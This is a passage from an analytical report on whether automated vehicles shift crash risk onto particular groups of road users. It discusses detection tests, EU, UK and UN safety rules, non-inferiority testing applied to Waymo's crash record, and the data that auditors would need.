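The effect of this delay depends on how much room the car has left when it stops. In AAA's night tests with ordinary clothing, the Camry avoided the dummy with at least 1.4 metres to spare, so it could have braked 0.05 seconds later and still missed the dummy. The Tesla's four successful runs left between 26 and 46 centimetres. At its speed when automatic braking began, the Tesla would have travelled about 40 centimetres further if it had braked 0.05 seconds later, enough to hit the dummy in three of the four runs.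 The same detection gap could therefore greatly raise the Tesla's risk to children but would hardly affect the Camry's.

A small gap can also be dangerous if the misses are concentrated on the same person. Suppose a detector misses walkers in 10% of images, scattered at random, and wheelchair users in 11%, because one wheelchair user in 100 is never detected as the car approaches. The gap is only 1 point, but the car might not brake for that person. An auditor should record the longest run of misses for each person as well as the overall miss rate.

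Next, tracking software links detections over time to work out where each person is going. This step can fail even if the detector works, as it did when Uber's software kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. If a policy discarded earlier positions more often for people pushing bicycles than for other pedestrians, a test of single images would not reveal it.

Other sensors can detect pedestrians the camera misses. If the camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each miss one wheelchair user in 100 for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in 10,000. If both miss them because of their low profile, the figure could remain close to one in 100. Adding sensors also doesn't guarantee that a car will slow. In the IIHS clothing tests, two of the three SUVs had radar as well as cameras, and two never slowed for the reflective strips, so at least one of those two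 had radar.

Once a car has detected a person, its planner and brakes determine what happens next. Even with perfect detection, a planner could wait longer before braking for one group than for another, as Qwen-3's answers suggest. In a car with automatic emergency braking, a human driver may act first. Reflective strips make people easier for that driver to recognise, so they may reduce the total risk even from a car whose automatic braking fails to respond to the wearer. A driverless car has no driver as backup, so the same fault in its software would be much more dangerous.

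### Unequal treatment, fragility and exposure

Even if injury records show that one group suffers more, the control policy may not be the reason. The number of serious injuries in a group is

encounters with the car × collisions per encounter × serious injuries per collision

In this invented example, three groups each have three times as many serious injuries as a comparison group of the same size, and the reason differs for each group.

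| Group | Encounters | Collisions per encounter | Serious injuries per collision | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pedestrians | × 1 | × 1 | × 3 | × 3 |
| Road workers | × 3 | × 1 | × 1 | × 3 |
| Wheelchair users | × 1 | × 3 | × 1 | × 3 |

Older pedestrians in the example are more fragile, and road workers are more exposed. Only the wheelchair users face a learned disparity, because the car hits them more often in the same situation. In practice, these causes often overlap. A child may be harder to detect and, as Tyndall's results for tall vehicles suggest, also more likely to die when hit.

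Death counts alone cannot distinguish the three. According to AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection Effective Rates Rising*, vehicles killed an average of 23 American roadside assistance workers a year from 2020 to 2024. Because these people work beside moving traffic, many of them might be killed even if every car detected them perfectly. They often wear high-visibility clothing, so the figure shows why a failure to detect it would matter, but not whether such a failure has killed anybody.

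Children run into the road more often than adults do, so some of the difference between their raw collision rates per encounter would come from pedestrian behavior. To isolate the car's contribution, an auditor should compare collisions or safety margins in encounters that gave the car the same time and space to react.

Comparing two versions of the software removes much of this problem, because an update does not change how fragile people are. Suppose an update lowers collisions with adults by 10% and raises collisions with children by 20%. If both groups' behaviour and exposure stayed the same, the update has moved risk onto children. Exposure needs to be checked separately, because the company may have started sending its cars past more schools in the same month. That would also put more children at risk, but retraining the detector would not fix it, because the cause would be the choice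 of routes.

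## The European recommendation that no group of road users be made worse off

In 2020 Bonnefon and colleagues, 14 experts advising the European Commission, recommended that automated vehicles put no category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does. Governments have since written parts of this idea into law, mostly in weaker terms, but have not specified how a company would prove compliance.

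### What the experts recommended

Under the first recommendation, an automated vehicle should not increase the physical harm to its users or to the road users it meets, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. No category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should be at greater risk than under that benchmark. Lower emissions or less congestion cannot make up for extra injuries. The recommendation applies to each new model and each update, so a company could not use the good record of the rest of its fleet to justify a harmful update.

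The benchmark should use conventional cars with the same safety features as the automated vehicles, driven on similar roads in similar weather. Matching the safety features would expose what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy, in which better equipment, such as brakes, masks worse driving.

The fifth recommendation aims to correct existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each group's share of deaths with its share of time spent on the road. If cyclists accounted for 2% of that time and 8% of the deaths, a regulator could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, even if other road users got less. The car must be able to detect the favoured group reliably, and total harm to any other group must not rise above its current baseline.

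Under the two recommendations, the direction of a shift matters. A car that moves 5 centimetres towards a lorry to give a cyclist more room satisfies both, provided its occupants stay at least as safe as in a conventional car. Moving the same distance towards the cyclist instead might still satisfy the first recommendation, but it works against the fifth.

These recommendations are not binding. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council welcomed the research but wanted a firmer position on the baseline.

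The German ethics commission was less demanding in 2017. Its second rule allows a vehicle to be licensed only if it achieves a positive risk balance. Its third, as Koopman and Widen summarise it, allows any technically unavoidable risk that remains once the vehicle has done so. Both rules concern total harm. The commission also wanted to minimise risk to vulnerable road users and opposed software that decides whom to hit in an unavoidable crash.

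In a joint report in January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on changes to the law, recommended avoiding transfers of risk to vulnerable groups. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the three safety standards the commissions had consulted on: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The second would not have covered rear-end crashes blamed on the driver behind. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but agreed on little else. The commissions therefore recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

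### What became law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already in force and governs type approval (the official certification of a vehicle model) for fully automated vehicles. These vehicles must be free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as an increase in "the overall level of risk for the vehicle occupants and other road users" compared with manual driving. Because this definition combines the risks to users and bystanders, a policy could raise bystanders' risk and still comply if users' risk fell by at least as much.

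*Towards common ethical and safe ‘behaviour’ standards for automated vehicles* (Papadimitriou, Farah and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of four ethical approaches to a crash. Total deaths were comparable across the approaches, but the mix of victims varied considerably.

The EU regulation also has a stricter clause among its requirements for emergency operation, when the car has to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Under this clause, protecting life outside the vehicle must not be "subordinated" to protecting life inside it. Read alone, the clause would forbid a risk shift, but a car that routinely passes cyclists 5 centimetres closer than it needs to is in normal operation, where the corresponding requirement is to keep "appropriate distances". ETSC also objected that the tests in a draft of the regulation mostly concerned other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians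 and cyclists in cities.

Crash counts will provide little evidence in Europe for now, because the EU has limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 cars each drove 50,000 miles in a year and were as safe as Waymo's, they would have about two injury crashes with pedestrians between them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit in March 2026, starting with cars that park themselves.

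Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain become safer than they would be without these vehicles, but neither aim protects any particular group of road users.

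The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026. Its sixth principle is that the vehicles should improve safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, although the department also writes that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. The draft does not define a proportionate increase, so it is unclear whether policy B, with 10% more injuries to bystanders and 20% fewer to users, would comply.

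Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying traffic rules. This principle could matter more than the sixth, because leaving impaired drivers out of the human record changed the result for policy B from an unequal benefit to a risk shift.

The statement was still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft as a sensible foundation. The government expects to have the full regulatory framework in place by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

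The department decided against a numerical target because it expects early British fleets to be too small for statistically significant results, and because crash figures are available only after a vehicle is authorised. It plans instead to assess behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, reasoning that vehicles which drive like careful and competent people will collectively be as safe as those people. An examiner assessing behaviour could catch a car that squeezes past cyclists, but would probably approve both a car that leaves them 150 centimetres and one that leaves 145.

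A UN regulation on self-driving cars was close to taking effect in early December 2026, but not yet in force. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), countries adopted the rules at a UN agency on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and under the treaty the regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

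Under the UN rules, automated driving must at least match a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, its reports on vehicles in use and its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human standard and let them choose between several approaches, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Two companies could then use different human baselines on the same streets.

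### Testing that no group is worse off

When there are few crashes, an auditor who finds no statistically significant difference in harm to cyclists between two versions of the software has almost no evidence that the update is safe for them. Small samples rarely produce significant differences, even when the risk has changed a lot.

Medical researchers have a better method for showing that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an old one. It is called non-inferiority testing, and an auditor could apply it to software like this:

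1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the largest increase in risk that is acceptable. (This is different from a safety margin, which is a distance or a time.) A margin of 10% means a rate ratio of 1.10.
2. Calculate the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio.
3. Approve the update only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

The table applies both methods to invented crash counts, with equal mileage under each version.

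| Crashes, old and new version | Rate ratio and 95% interval | Significant increase? | Non-inferior at a 10% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 1.20 (0.52 to 2.78) | No | No |
| 1,000 and 1,100 | 1.10 (1.01 to 1.20) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 and 10,200 | 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05) | No | Yes |
| 40,000 and 41,200 | 1.03 (1.02 to 1.04) | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, the company could truthfully report no significant difference, although the risk may have nearly tripled. In the bottom row, the update passes the test even though it has almost certainly increased the risk. Setting the margin therefore means deciding how much harm to tolerate, which here includes 1,200 more crashes.

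The two methods need similar amounts of data. For an update that leaves the risk unchanged, an 80% chance of meeting the 10% margin requires about 1,700 crashes under each version, compared with the 1,650 needed to detect a 10% increase. When there are too few crashes, the update stays on the road under the usual test until an auditor proves harm, whereas under a non-inferiority test the company cannot deploy it widely until it has shown that any harm is below the margin.

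This moves the burden of proof from the auditor to the company, which gives the company a reason to keep good records. Missing mileage and vague crash reports make it harder for an auditor to prove harm, but they also make it harder for a company to prove safety. Papadimitriou and colleagues mention a common suggestion that society would find the risk unacceptable only if total traffic casualties rose noticeably. That standard has the same flaw as the usual test, since poor records could hide such a rise.

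The first European recommendation, read literally, allows no increase in risk, so the margin would be zero. But an update that changed nothing would then fail about 97.5% of the time, no matter how many miles it drove. Only updates that made every group safer would have a good chance of approval. A regulator that wants to allow neutral updates has to accept a margin above zero.

The update would have to meet the margin separately for each group. This does not require the stricter thresholds that limit false alarms when an auditor searches many groups for harm, because an update that raises any one group's risk by 10% has at most a 2.5% chance of approval. But harmless updates would fail more often. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 33% of the time.

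### The test applied to Waymo

Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected from its benchmark for human drivers. The rate ratio is 0.08 and the upper end of its interval is 0.16, so the cars easily meet a 10% margin and would also pass a test that required them to be 80% safer than human drivers. With the lower human rate from the IIHS study, the upper end is 0.63, which still meets the 10% margin.

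For cyclists, the cars pass with Waymo's own benchmark, where the upper end is 0.26, but fail with the IIHS rate, where it is 1.25. An auditor using the usual test with the IIHS rate would have reported no significant difference and might have been reassured.

The European recommendation applies to each update, and a new version could quickly meet the human benchmark for pedestrians. By Waymo's benchmark, it would need to drive about 10 million miles with no injury crash involving a pedestrian, or 15 million with one. A version as safe as Waymo's cars have been so far would have a 94% chance of passing within 15 million miles, which the fleet drives in under four weeks.

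However, like any comparison with human drivers, this test can miss a large increase in danger from one version to the next. After three months on the road, a version five times as dangerous to pedestrians as its predecessor would still have a more than 90% chance of passing.

Using the previous version as the baseline would solve that problem in principle, but no fleet could meet the test. If a new version had no injury crashes with pedestrians in its first 52 million miles, about three months of driving, the interval for its crash rate relative to Waymo's record so far would still extend up to 3.6. Even if it drove all 271 million miles with one such crash instead of seven, the upper end would be 1.11, just above the margin. Two equally safe versions would each need about 67 billion miles for an 80% chance of passing, which would take more than 300 years at the fleet's present pace. A regulator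 that required this test would block nearly every update, including those that fix known dangers.

Passing distances are a more practical measure for comparing versions. The auditor could approve an update only if the lower end of the interval for the change in average distance is above −1 centimetre. If distances vary as much as in the earlier lane example, a 1 centimetre reduction would make passes closer than 90 centimetres about 8% more common. An update that changed nothing would need about 14,000 passes under each version to have an 80% chance of approval. Under that example's assumptions, the fleet would make these passes in roughly one to five months.

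Small increases could still add up over many updates, so the regulator should also set a margin for the total change since a fixed early version.

### Which groups count

Bonnefon and colleagues group road users by how they travel. Koopman and Widen add road workers, older people, people with disabilities and people with darker skin, among others. The draft British principles mention children, older adults and disabled people as well as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

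None of these lists has a separate category for people in the car behind, the bystanders for whom Waymo's record is least reassuring. The European category of vehicle passengers could combine them with the robotaxi's own riders, which would hide a shift of risk between the two groups. The recommendation also distinguishes users from other road users, and an auditor should keep that distinction within every category.

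A longer list nominally protects more people, but each additional group has fewer crashes and makes a harmless update more likely to fail. A regulator could apply the crash test to a few groups chosen in advance, including people in following vehicles, and use matched tests of detection and braking for smaller groups, such as children and wheelchair users.

### Whether to allow a small shift

The official standards mostly use some version of human driving as the baseline, and there is a good case for requiring nothing more. Suppose an update would cause one more injury crash with a pedestrian over Waymo's total distance, raising the count from seven to eight, but would prevent five other injury crashes. Pedestrians would still be 91% safer than with human drivers, and blocking the update would result in four more injury crashes overall.

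A strict comparison with the previous version would also penalise the safest companies, because each improvement would become the company's new minimum while a competitor could keep operating cars ten times as dangerous to pedestrians. Some respondents to the British government's earlier call for evidence similarly warned that a standard above careful and competent driving could delay deployment and its benefits.

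But with human drivers as the baseline, Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians could rise from seven to 93 before pedestrians counted as worse off. The existing software's record shows that most of those 86 additional crashes are avoidable. The people hit would take little comfort in the fact that pedestrians faced the same risk before automation.

The best argument for a small shift is that the company cannot get the benefit any other way. A regulator could accept one if total harm falls, every group stays safer than under human driving, and the company shows that it tried to keep the benefit without the shift. The company should have to prove the last point because only it can retrain the software and test the alternatives. The EU regulation provides some basis for asking for this proof, because a manufacturer must take the "technology state-of-the-art" into account, where available, when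 it sets its criteria for acceptable risk.

### The records an auditor would need

To apply these tests, an auditor needs more than a list of crashes.

| Record | What regulators collect |
|---|---|
| Miles by month, place, software version and whether anyone was on board | NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report mileage |
| Software version at the time of each crash | The EU requires the vehicle to record this with each logged event |
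| Injuries to users and bystanders, counted separately | NHTSA's form has one field for the worst injury, and the EU's definition of a critical event also covers both groups together |
| Distances to other road users in ordinary driving | The EU's list of logged events covers collisions, emergency manoeuvres and some lane changes, but not ordinary passes |
| Simulations of the old, new and alternative versions | The EU requires companies to document the simulations they use to support approval |

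On 28 April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to improve its crash data. It wants monthly mileage and police-style injury codes, which Teoh and colleagues also recommend, along with one up-to-date record for each crash and a standard code for each vehicle's part in it. Companies would have to specify the damage, because "minor damage" in their reports sometimes seems to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windscreen. They would also have to state whether the car was driving itself immediately before impact, rather than at any time in the previous 30 seconds. IIHS opposes letting companies black out entire written accounts and questions why they remove road names.

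These changes would make comparisons with human drivers faster and more reliable, but an auditor still could not calculate the two rate ratios for each update.

IIHS wants to align the reporting threshold with the crashes that people report to the police, which would greatly reduce the number of full reports and could make a shift harder to find. It proposes a simpler procedure for less severe crashes if NHTSA still wants reports of them. The simpler form should still record which vehicle hit which, to preserve the early warning about risk to drivers behind a robotaxi.

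Britain can still specify what records it needs before large fleets arrive. The Department for Transport has legal powers to require data and punish companies that don't comply, but it is still deciding how to use them. The transport secretary must also report on the fleet's performance every year. If companies had to supply mileage and separate injury counts for users and each group of bystanders, the annual report could include both rate ratios.

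Access to data is a separate problem, because companies and regulators keep much of the useful data. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report serious crashes to the authorities without delay and to send an annual report to the authority that approved the vehicle. Other EU and national laws govern access to the data stored in the vehicle. Bonnefon and colleagues wanted governments to encourage access to collision and near-collision data for independent investigators and researchers. A non-inferiority test would give companies a reason to share such data, since a company that withheld its passing distances could not show that its update met the margin.
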